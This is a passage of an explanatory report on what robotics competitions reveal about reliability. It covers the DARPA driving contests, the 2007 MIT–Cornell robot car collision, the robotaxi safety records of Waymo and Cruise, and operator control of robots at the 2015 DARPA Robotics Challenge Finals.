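# What robotics competitions show about the gap between demonstrations and reliable deployment

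## What robot competitions test and the terms used to judge them

At a robotics competition, robots attempt a task before judges on a fixed day, on a course their builders do not control. Governments, universities and companies have used these contests since the early 2000s to find out what robots can do outside the laboratory, and the results depend heavily on the task. In August 2026, a humanoid robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. At the same games, only three of the twelve teams that competed on one day of the firefighting event finished it, according to Sun's *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026).

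A running track is flat and hardly changes between attempts. The firefighting robots had half an hour in the rain to identify two hazardous substances, shut three valves and put out a fire. The organisers chose the valves and the positions of the substances at random.

### Contests, demonstrations and deployment

A demonstration is arranged to show that a system can do something, under conditions its presenters choose. Company videos are the usual example. In a competition, organisers set the course, rules and timing, and outsiders watch and score the runs. Deployment is routine use for real work, where failures have consequences and nobody selects which runs count.

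Demonstrations, competitions, laboratory tests and deployments differ greatly in the number of attempts they involve. A company can film all week and publish one success. This is a curated run, which is shown to the public because it succeeded and is chosen from attempts that are not all reported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in its review of robot capabilities that most robotics demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips. Teams at the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, had two runs on two days. Laboratory tests of robot arms typically use 20 to 30 real-world trials per comparison, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). For deployment, Epoch AI cites a laundry robot from the company DYNA Robotics that folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three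 months.

Human help is easy to miss in a video because the person with the controller may be off camera. Contest rules specify who may help and when. Deployed robots can have human help, but someone has to pay for it. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses, said publicly that a person had to control the robots remotely in many unusual situations.

At a contest, spectators report the failures. A compilation of falls from the 2015 finals, published by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, drew 1.4 million views in its first month. But a company that deploys robots keeps its own records and need not publish them. Epoch AI's estimate that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time is based on interviews with roboticists.

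Contests are still artificial. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* complained that only one of the eight tasks first proposed survived intact into the finals, and that teams could place their robot in its car before the clock started. Teams also knew a lot about the door handle, the valve and the vehicle in advance. Even so, losing control of the test made a large difference. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues observed that their field had produced many convincing videos, yet most robots performed poorly and often fell when someone else ran the test. As competitors writing about their own profession, they had little to gain from reporting this.

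### Turning a valve at three levels of human control

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. To turn a valve, for example, the operator watches the robot's camera feed while using a joystick or virtual-reality controller to move its hand to the wheel, close its fingers and rotate its wrist, correcting the movements throughout.

In supervised autonomy, the robot plans and carries out parts of a task while a person chooses goals, corrects the robot and approves steps. Most teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge worked roughly this way. The operator marked the valve in a camera image or in a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a laser scanner returns. On many robots, software then refined the position, estimated the valve's size and moved the arm according to a plan the team had written for that one task. According to Atkeson and colleagues, marking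 the object was typically all the operator had to do if everything went well.

Full autonomy means that the robot completes the whole task with no human input after the start. The University of Bonn built a wheeled robot, Mario, to turn a valve autonomously at the 2017 Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge (MBZIRC). *Team NimbRo at MBZIRC 2017* (Schwarz, Droeschel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Mario drove between satellite-positioned waypoints in a 60-by-60-metre arena until its laser scanner detected a panel. It circled to the front, used a neural network to help choose the right wrench from six, gripped it and turned the valve stem one full revolution. People watched through a webcam only so that they could stop the robot. Mario won, while a team that teleoperated its robot through the same task came fifth, so a team's ranking does not show how much of the task its robot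 did without human control.

Full autonomy can also be narrow. The Bonn team learned during the competition that the panel would stand somewhere along a known arc. They also found no obstacles on the terrain, so they switched off most of the obstacle avoidance to gain speed. Atkeson and colleagues imagined a much broader autonomy, in which a robot told to "turn valve 204 counterclockwise" would look up the valve on a map of the building, find a suitable plan in a library covering many kinds of valve, and adapt it. No robot at the DARPA Robotics Challenge operated at that level.

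Even people who were there disagree about whether to call the robots teleoperated or autonomous. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that no robot at the contest was fully either one. The engineers of Team IHMC, which came second, later described their own 2015 runs as "scrupulous direct teleoperation" in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The Robot Report, however, said the same team used a sliding scale of autonomy, with a person taking over when the robot seemed stuck. The accounts probably differ partly because IHMC's engineers were comparing 2015 with a newer robot that gets through doors automatically in tens of seconds. But operators also wanted to switch quickly between commanding single joints, pointing at a target and selecting a whole task, so one run could contain several levels of control. It is therefore safer to ask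 what the operator did at each step than to rely on the label.

### Reliability, and the ways a run goes wrong

Reliability is the probability that a system completes its task under stated conditions, over a stated number of attempts or length of time. A percentage without those conditions can mislead. Suppose a robot succeeds at each of eight tasks 95% of the time, and the result of one task does not affect the others. Its chance of completing all eight is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%.

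Engineers often measure the reliability of machines that run continuously by the mean time between failures, which is total operating time divided by the number of failures. Atkeson and colleagues put this figure at hours, or at most days, for their Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time between failures. If *M* were ten hours, for example, a robot would complete a one-hour contest run without failure about 90% of the time, but an eight-hour shift only about 45% of the time.

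Such figures also depend on how much help the robot had. An intervention is any human action during a run that rescues, corrects or restarts the robot, and a reset is an intervention that returns it to a starting point. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, distinguishes physical rescue from remote correction. Their controller stopped the robot when it detected signs of an approaching catastrophe, so a supervisor could then fix the problem from a distance. A robot that needs physical rescue is useless in a contaminated building, where nobody can walk in and pick it up, whereas in a warehouse a person can free a jammed robot for the cost of their labor.

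A critical incident is an event in a run, such as a fall, a collision or a dropped tool, that harms or threatens the robot or the task. Researchers define the term differently. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, included any situation in which the robot could damage itself, a victim or the surroundings. Under that definition, passing safely through a very narrow gap is a critical incident with a good outcome, although they coded only incidents with bad outcomes. Some incidents begin with an operator error, which is a wrong or mistimed command or a missed warning that causes a failure or a delay.

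Brittle behaviour works under the practised conditions and fails when they change slightly. KAIST, the Korean team that won the 2015 finals, had trouble because the drill bit there was a little longer than the one it had practised with. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that the system was not trained or tuned on. Epoch AI describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but treats it as an exception because transfer has barely been tested for most household tasks. A robot can repeat a practised task very reliably and still be brittle, so anyone reporting a success rate should also describe what varied between attempts.

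### Why DARPA pays for contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its driving contests grew out of a defence bill for fiscal year 2001, which called for one third of operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015 (SPIE, *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*). Congress had also authorised the department to award cash prizes, and Defense Media Network describes this authority as the foundation of the agency's contests. In a retrospective on the first race, DARPA (2014) said it wanted to reach beyond its usual defence contractors. It offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert in under ten hours.

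A rule like that pays for a single success. This suits the purposes of such prizes, which include proving that a technology is feasible and educating the public, according to Stine's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2009). Stine also notes concerns that rivals may withhold useful information from one another and that several teams may pay to solve the same problem. To learn how often the winning machine would finish on an ordinary day, a buyer needs a different test.

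Organisers have changed the conditions from one event to the next. At the 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, teams had external power, constant contact with their robots and half an hour for each task (Robohub, *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 2015). At the 2015 finals, they had one hour for all eight tasks, using battery power and a degraded radio link. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) compares missions with and without an operator in an adapted version of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge.

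The Beijing games are newer and much larger. They drew 280 teams in their first year (Euronews, *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing*, 2025) and 666 in their second (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). Their rules on control differ by event. Huawei, a technology partner of the games, estimated that more than 40% of the 2026 events required full autonomy (SBS, *Faster than Usain Bolt*).

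| Date | Contest | Task | Who could control the robot | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | DARPA Grand Challenge | Drive 142 miles of desert | Nobody | DARPA |
| Autumn 2005 | Second Grand Challenge | Drive 132 miles in southern Nevada | Nobody | DARPA |
| 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge | Drive a mock city course in moving traffic | Nobody | DARPA |
| December 2013 | DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials | Disaster-response tasks, one at a time | Remote operators; resets between tasks | Robohub |
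| June 2015 | DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals | Eight tasks in one hour | Remote operators over a degraded link | Robohub |
| 2017 | MBZIRC, Challenge 2 | Find a panel, choose a wrench, turn a valve | Nobody for the winner; one team teleoperated | Schwarz and colleagues |
| Published 2022 | Adapted DARPA Subterranean Challenge | 16 search-and-rescue missions | An operator in some missions, nobody in others | Robinson et al. |
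| April 2026 | Beijing E-Town half-marathon | Run a half-marathon | The winner navigated autonomously | Xinhua |
| August 2025 and August 2026 | World Humanoid Robot Games | Sports and simulated work | Differs by event | Euronews, SBS |

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about the causes of failure comes from the teams, because only they know that a parameter was wrong or that somebody pressed the wrong button. Some are frank about such mistakes. In *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), the Bonn team admits that an operator triggered the wrong motion in its second run at the 2015 finals. But teams reported voluntarily, so the accounts may over-represent those with the time and inclination to explain themselves. Atkeson and colleagues, who wrote the main compilation, were also competitors, and one of their aims was to settle a dispute between their team and another from the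 same university. Interviews are also limited, because operators can report only what they noticed. One told Robinson et al. that the robots might have entered dangerous areas without anyone seeing it from the operator's position.

Observer studies avoid the problem of teams judging themselves. Scholtz and colleagues filmed robots and operators' screens at a 2003 rescue contest and analysed twelve runs by the three best teams. They found 52 critical incidents, more than four per run. Two people coded the runs. One missed nine incidents and the other missed six, so only 71% were spotted by both. They agreed almost perfectly on how to classify the incidents they had both seen, so the main difficulty was noticing incidents, and a study with a single observer would undercount them. Explaining the incidents is harder still. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge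 Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) correlated task attempts, times and critical incidents with the way each team controlled its robot. A team with a good interface may also have had a better robot or more practice, so a correlation cannot easily isolate the effect of the interface.

Vehicle and robot logs hold sensor readings, estimated positions and commands, often recorded many times a second. They can show what happened and in what order. Atkeson and colleagues used theirs to show the sideways force on Atlas when it caught on a door frame in rehearsal, and the controller's delay in lifting a foot. But logs also reproduce the sensors' errors. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell, and a log of its perceived terrain would contain the same mistake. Teams also usually hold the logs and decide what to publish.

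Press accounts appear fastest and are often the only record of a smaller event, but they give little detail about methods and are sometimes wrong. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) first gave the winning sprint as 8.84 seconds and later corrected it to 8.64. It does not mention whether anyone was steering. For the previous year's games, Euronews reported a winning time of 21.50 seconds, while Global Times put the best time at "over 12 seconds". The two may refer to different races, but neither article explains the difference. Press accounts also differ in their conclusions. Popular Science called the 2015 finals a bust, while Robohub's writer concluded from them that robots were ready for limited, potentially lifesaving work in the real world.

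## The DARPA driving contests and the 2007 collision between two robot cars

DARPA held three driving contests between 2004 and 2007, and the results improved quickly. No vehicle finished the first race, but five finished the second, nineteen months later. In 2007, six of eleven finalists completed a course with moving traffic. During that event, MIT's car Talos and Cornell's car Skynet collided at little more than walking pace. Both went on to finish, and the two teams later combined their logs to work out what had happened.

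### From 7 miles to 132

The 2004 route ran 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. About three hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a disc with some 2,000 points along the route. The vehicles could use satellite positioning to head for the next point, but they had to cope with whatever lay in between. Fifteen vehicles qualified, two withdrew just before the race, and only eight got past the start, according to SIGNAL's *Racing Toward Robotics*. Most of the causes in the table come from DARPA, as reported in Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) and Nagle's *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (2004).

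| Team | Miles | What stopped the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 | Left the road on a switchback and stuck on a bank; rubber from the tyres caught fire |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Stuck on an embankment |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Stuck on a football-sized rock after officials paused it to let a tow truck pass |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Throttle problem on a steep hill |
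| Team Caltech | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not go on |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and did not find it again in 90 minutes |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | Tangled in wire |

The others failed at or near the start. Virginia Tech's brakes locked, for example, and Team ENSCO's vehicle flipped over. The Washington Times (2004) also mentioned broken axles and faulty satellite navigation equipment. Nagle, a member of a rival team, pointed out that no vehicle had run long enough to show what would work in the desert. Any problems that would have appeared later in the race therefore went undetected.

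Accounts of the best run differ. Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come* attributed its end to a six-inch misjudgement on a switchback, which suggests bad luck. In Route Fifty's report, however, Jay Gowdy, a technical adviser to the team, described a chain of failures. The vehicle had already broken off its front fender and the sensors mounted on it, so it had only satellite coordinates to steer by when it left the road. Nagle blamed the laser scanners, which measured one line of ground at a time. He was hardly neutral, since his own team had tried to get a 3D scanner built, but later vehicles support his diagnosis. By 2007, Talos and Skynet each carried a roof scanner with 64 lasers.

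The second race, in October 2005, covered 132 miles. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that 21 of the 23 starters got further than the previous year's best vehicle. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Five vehicles finished, but the fifth, a truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph, so it must have taken nearly 13 hours against a limit of ten. The vehicle in twelfth place managed only 26 miles.

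DARPA had chosen the starters through short tests, including three runs on a course of about 200 metres, and found that the test scores correlated well with results in the desert. This is decent evidence that a short test can rank vehicles.

### Eleven robots in traffic

DARPA held the 2007 Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California. Each robot had to complete three missions, roughly 55 to 60 miles in all, while obeying California traffic law. Professional drivers in 30 Ford Tauruses provided the other traffic. DARPA released a map of the roads two days before the race but gave each team its list of checkpoints only five minutes before its start.

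The map helped some teams more than others. The leaders of the winning teams said they had programmed satellite coordinates along the course into their cars, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). MIT's leader, John Leonard, said his team had expected little access to satellite positioning and had built a car that relied mainly on its own sensors. He had not realised that DARPA would let teams program in coordinates. MIT added about 100 points of its own before the final, but its car, Talos, still gave priority to the lanes its sensors detected. MIT therefore received no extra credit for tackling a harder version of the problem, and its car looked hesitant beside the winners.

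Officials removed five robots during the first mission. Oren wrote in an eyewitness report, *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, that two were removed for driving so slowly that they held up traffic. TerraMax, back for another attempt, stood still for twenty minutes while trying to park, then accelerated over a kerb towards a building before officials stopped it.

### The collision, from both cars' logs

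About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet and Talos approached the same junction, where a single lane joined a one-way circuit. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs what happened next from both cars' logs. Members of both teams wrote the paper, which makes it harder for either side to shift the blame.

Skynet arrived first. Its software represented the lane by joining waypoints with straight lines, which works on a straight road but cut off part of this sharp turn. Concrete barriers filled much of the remaining space. The planner only generated paths inside the lane, so a small error in a barrier's measured position could make the turn appear impossible, and the car braked. Then the software matched some sensor readings to the wrong objects and registered a nonexistent obstacle in the lane. It disappeared after about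 two seconds, but the planner had already classed the lane as blocked, and Skynet reversed almost to the stop line.

On its next attempt, Skynet stopped again because of small errors in the laser readings. The software now ignored the lane boundaries, but the barriers still seemed to block the way. Cornell's engineers had ruled out a second reverse at this stage to prevent an endless loop, so the car started a timer and waited.

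Talos was behind Skynet and Skynet's chase vehicle, in which a DARPA driver followed the robot with a radio switch that could stop it. Talos should have queued behind them, but a bug had made the lane on its internal map three metres too wide on the left, so it drove past the chase vehicle to the stop line. Its software checked for traffic approaching from the left, found none and set a new goal further down the circuit. To get there, Talos had to go around Skynet and then turn right into the lane.

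Just as Talos pulled out, a slight change in Skynet's sensor readings made its path appear clear, and Skynet began to move.

| Time from contact | Skynet | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds before | Starts forward at low speed; planner disregards Talos, which is outside its lane | Passes on the left; software represents Skynet as a group of static objects |
| 1 second before | Begins tracking Talos as a moving obstacle, with barriers on one side and Talos on the other | Turning right to join the lane |
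| 0.55 seconds before | About to lose track of Talos, which is almost too close to sense | Planner finds no safe path left |
| 0.40 seconds before | Continues at the same speed and heading | Coasting; DARPA sends a pause command |
| Contact | Front left corner hits Talos | Moving at 1.5 metres per second |
| 0.75 seconds after | Speed falls quickly to zero | At rest |

Talos was travelling at about two metres per second when its planner ran out of safe paths, so it had roughly a metre to stop.

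### What each car took the other for

Talos's software sorted everything into static and moving obstacles, with no category for vehicles, and it counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. Skynet was travelling at about half that speed. If Skynet had been above that threshold, the software would have marked the space ahead of it as off limits, and Talos would have given way. Below the threshold, the software made no prediction, so on each update it treated Skynet as a static object in a slightly different place.

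MIT chose this design after an earlier version, which tried to recognise vehicles by size and position, made a mistake in a test in June 2007. The robot briefly lost sight of a car at a junction, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and took its turn. The high threshold was needed because a moving robot sees more of a wall or a parked car as it goes, so the visible part appears to shift. With a low threshold, Talos would have kept braking for walls.

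Skynet's software for tracking individual vehicles did not help here. Skynet's side-facing lasers scanned vertically and could not measure speed, so the car stopped registering Talos as a moving object while Talos was alongside. The planner had also excluded Talos because it was outside the lane. In effect, Cornell's engineers had assumed that a car outside the lane would stay there.

A human driver who saw Skynet stop, reverse and stop again would have concluded that its next move was unpredictable, but neither car's software could make that kind of inference. Earlier in the race, a human driver had mounted the kerb to get around Skynet when it was paused in the oncoming lane, although there was enough room on the road. DARPA's traffic drivers could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels for clues.

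Better recognition would not have fully solved this problem. Fletcher and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded images, and it found Skynet in only some frames and misidentified trees and clutter as vehicles. Even a perfect detector would have shown only Skynet's current movement, which could not be used to predict its next move because it kept stopping and starting. The researchers suggested that cars could transmit their planned movements to one another, but acknowledged that this would fail wherever some vehicles lacked the equipment.

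### The cause and the assumptions behind it

The immediate cause of the collision was that Skynet moved forward while Talos was turning across its front, and neither had time to stop. The map bug was also necessary, since without it Talos would have stayed in the queue. Fletcher and colleagues thought the bug was of little interest and called it a gap in testing. That makes sense for researchers looking for general problems, but an operator would have to take the bug more seriously, because passengers are exposed to bugs as well as to deep problems.

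Several design choices allowed the bug to cause a crash. Talos normally kept a gap in front of and behind other cars in its lane, but its software dropped this precaution inside junctions, where MIT expected stationary objects to be signposts, traffic islands or trees. In an emergency, Talos was designed to brake as hard as possible while steering along its last safe path, which turned towards Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues argued that the software should have allowed Talos to cross a lane boundary in an emergency to avoid a collision.

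The contest itself had encouraged the strict adherence to lanes. In one qualifying test, robots had to merge into heavy two-way traffic between concrete barriers, so the teams tuned their cars to get into the lane quickly. Both cars still did this on the one-way circuit, where there was no oncoming traffic to avoid and the behavior did harm.

MIT also had no way to rehearse such an encounter. Its simulator could run one robot among vehicles that followed fixed paths. The team had considered simulating several robots together but decided there was no time.

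### Six other incidents

Fletcher and colleagues listed seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race, and Talos was involved in five of them. Talos appears so often partly because they had complete logs only for Talos and Skynet, and relied on the webcast and other teams' contributions for the rest.

The most similar case came an hour and a half earlier. Talos was heading for the exit of an open area when Caroline, a car from the German team CarOLO, crept towards it. Here too, Talos's software treated the other car as a static object and kept planning new routes around it. Talos braked too late, the cars touched, and Caroline was out of the race soon afterwards. Late in the day, Talos turned across the path of Ben, the University of Pennsylvania's car, which was also moving slowly enough to count as static, but Ben stopped.

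Talos did better when the other car was faster. When Caroline first turned across its path, Talos's software predicted where Caroline was going, and Talos made an emergency stop. Another time, Talos swerved around Virginia Tech's car, Odin, without help from DARPA. In the other two incidents, Skynet met oncoming robots while overtaking a queue, and Ben began to merge into a car that officials had just paused. DARPA stopped the robots both times.

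Three similar failures in one day make it hard to call the Skynet collision a freak event. Fletcher and colleagues emphasised that the robots had handled many equally complex situations, and concluded that the crash required mistaken assumptions in both cars. Both points can be true, because Talos's persistent weakness with slow vehicles led to contact only when the other car also did something odd, which was not rare on a course with eleven experimental robots.

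The public accounts were less reliable. DARPA's history calls the collision between MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet the day's "first true accident", and Oren described it as the first contact between robots, but Talos had already hit another robot car, Caroline. A Cornell team member told Oren that Skynet had stalled because of a bug in its throttle controller, but the joint study does not list this among the causes. MIT Technology Review reported that officials had not decided who was at fault.

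### What a finish leaves out

Both cars finished partly because they were moving slowly and partly through luck. Cornell mounted many of its sensors inside Skynet's bumper, so a harder knock could have ended its race. People also helped. DARPA paused the cars, and Oren reports that they were then "backed off and restarted". That counts as an intervention under the definition used earlier, although nobody drove the cars by remote control. Crews also cleaned the sensors and loaded new instructions between missions.

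Even the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, used its error-recovery software 17 times. Onlookers missed most of these recoveries, but Boss twice made an unnecessary U-turn after wrongly detecting a blocked lane, which added two miles. Stanford's Junior repeatedly drove two extra loops of one section, and a positioning error sent Odin partly off the road. All three count as finishers, as do Talos and Skynet. The number of recoveries, restarts and near misses would have been more useful than the finishing order to someone deciding whether to put such cars on public roads.

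The eleven robots drove roughly 400 miles in total and touched each other at least twice, or about 5,000 contacts per million miles. The conditions were unusual, and many such contacts would not have been reported to the police, but the rate gives some idea of how much work remained.

### From the air base to paid rides

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. By late 2010, its cars had covered about 140,000 miles with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who could take over. In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of the cars. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made the project a separate business, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo launched a paid service near Phoenix in 2018, at first with safety drivers in most cars, and opened a driverless service there to the general public in October 2020,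 almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge.

Waymo got that far by making the problem smaller. Its Phoenix service covered around 50 square miles of wide, sunny suburban roads that the company had mapped in detail. Staff in a remote centre could also respond when a car requested help, for instance by telling it which lane to use around a road closure, but the car still did the steering. A passenger would see an empty driver's seat whether or not the car was getting help. It is harder to establish how often a company needs this help, but in 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, said that its cars had remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time.

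The most serious warning came on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but here, as at Victorville, the car followed a rule that its engineers had written for a more ordinary situation.

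California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because it had not told officials about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

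MIT and Cornell published their logs and analysed the crash together. The collision happened in front of a crowd, nobody was hurt, and neither team had a business to protect. A company with permits at stake has much stronger reasons to keep quiet about a crash, so the quality of deployment data depends on the reporting rules and the people who enforce them.

### The record in 2026

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported in October that the fleet adds about 50 million miles every quarter. At that pace, it covers more distance each minute than the six finishers of the Urban Challenge together covered in a day.

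Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For serious crashes, Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). In 2025, when the total distance was 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

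The most useful check on Waymo's safety record is a study from outside the company. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures are more favorable, though the studies may count different kinds of crash. The IIHS result is also an average over several places, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception.

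Raw crash counts can also make a growing fleet look less safe than it is. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor, according to Enrico (2026) in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

Injuries per mile can also make driverless cars look safer than they are, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) showed from the state regulator's data that nearly half of its miles there now carry no passenger. Its injury rate would therefore be somewhat lower than that of human drivers even if its cars drove no better. This could hardly account for a gap of 82%, and it would not affect a count of all crashes. Deaths are so rare that comparing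 them needs hundreds of millions of miles, which makes them a harder test. Still, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do in the places where they operate.

### Did the contests predict this?

DARPA can reasonably claim some of the credit for driverless cars. In its ten-year retrospective, DARPA quoted one of its officers, Lt. Col. Scott Wadle, who called the competitors' fresh thinking "the spark that has triggered major advances" in the field. Waymo later used recognisably the same combination of laser scanners, detailed maps and layered planning software that won in 2007, and some of the same people built it. Those who came away from the Urban Challenge expecting city driving to be automated one day correctly predicted what cars would be able to do.

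The contests were a much worse guide to timing. In three and a half years, the best robots had gone from driving 7 miles of desert to driving a full day in traffic, and anyone extrapolating from that progress would have expected robotaxis within a few years. Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned combat vehicles was not met. The course at Victorville had no pedestrians or traffic lights, the robots drove at about 25 mph, and officials could stop every vehicle at once when something went wrong. Participants knew that the contest left out a lot. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Campbell, How and Murray drew on their experience of the race to describe research problems that would take a long time to solve. Campbell and How had also worked on the collision study.

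The two views are compatible. A contest with six finishers is good evidence that a task is possible, but not of when a company could offer it as a service. That depends on how quickly engineers can eliminate rare failures, and a six-hour race reveals only the common ones. The collision report was probably a better forecast than the finishing order. It identified slow vehicles, unclear intentions and rigid rules as difficulties that would remain after the bugs of 2007 were fixed, and in 2023 a Cruise car misclassified a crash and followed the wrong rule.

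## Operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

At DARPA's next big contest, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, people controlled the robots from a distance, often over a very poor link, whereas nobody could steer the cars at Victorville once a mission had begun. DARPA created the contest after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, when radiation kept workers out of places where they could have helped. Operators got the robots through most of the tasks, but they also caused many of the failures.

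### Eight tasks in one hour

The Japanese team Schaft won the Trials in December 2013, where robots attempted tasks one at a time. The Finals, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, drew 23 teams. Each robot had to drive a small utility vehicle to a mock disaster site, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in drywall, perform a surprise task, cross rough terrain or debris, and climb stairs. The surprise task was operating a large switch on the first day and moving a plug from one socket to another on the second.

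Once a robot was through the door, DARPA restricted its communications. The operators kept a continuous link of about 9,600 bits per second, on which a 100-kilobyte photograph would take well over a minute to send. A faster channel delivered images only in bursts. DARPA also banned safety lines, so a robot that lost its balance fell to the ground.

The times below are for each team's better run. The University of Bonn's team estimated them from video and published them in *NimbRo Rescue*.

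| Place | Team | Robot | Tasks | Total time | Cutting the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | DRC-HUBO, a humanoid that can kneel and roll on wheels | 8 | 44 min | 10 min |
| 2 | IHMC | Atlas, a humanoid on two legs | 8 | 50 min | 10 min |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue (Carnegie Mellon) | CHIMP, with tracks on its arms and legs | 8 | 55 min | 14 min |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue (Bonn) | Momaro, with four legs that end in wheels | 7 | 35 min | 12 min |
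| 5 | RoboSimian | RoboSimian, with four limbs and a set of wheels | 7 | 48 min | 13 min |

Bonn was the fastest of these teams but never attempted the stairs. Its robot, Momaro, had motors that overheated under load, and the robot could have fallen if the operators delayed while one of its legs was raised.

### Who did what

Operators mostly told the robots where things were. Software planned the robots' movements and kept them balanced, though operators could check and adjust the planned footsteps. Atkeson and colleagues found that the leading Atlas teams divided the work between operators and software in much the same way. They had asked partly because the Japanese press was blaming Japan's disappointing results on a lack of autonomy. If the best teams used similar amounts of autonomy, then autonomy probably does not explain much of the difference between them.

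Control could pass between operators many times during one task. To cut the drywall, a Bonn operator in a virtual-reality headset moved Momaro's gripper to the drill and triggered a stored grasp. A colleague started one motion that turned the hand over and another that closed it and switched on the drill. The crew listened for the motor through a microphone on the hand. The first operator then had the robot hold the drill up to the wall, software corrected the drill's angle, and a third person drove the robot forward while watching a distance reading.

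Momaro used a stored motion to cut the circle in the wall, but the robot was not quite lined up, so some of the material stayed in place. An operator noticed and broke it out by moving the arm upwards. The task counts as a success in a table of results, but it succeeded only because the operator improvised when the automatic cut failed.

Nine people ran Momaro. One controlled the lower body and another the arms, while the other seven adjusted the headset view, cleaned up the map, watched motor temperatures and triggered stored motions. In principle, two people could have operated the robot. The team thought the large crew had made it possible to prepare quickly, because each person could practise on one interface and improve it. The team began regular rehearsals of near-complete runs only about two weeks before the Finals. It also trained substitutes for the main jobs, because one illness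 could have severely hampered the crew.

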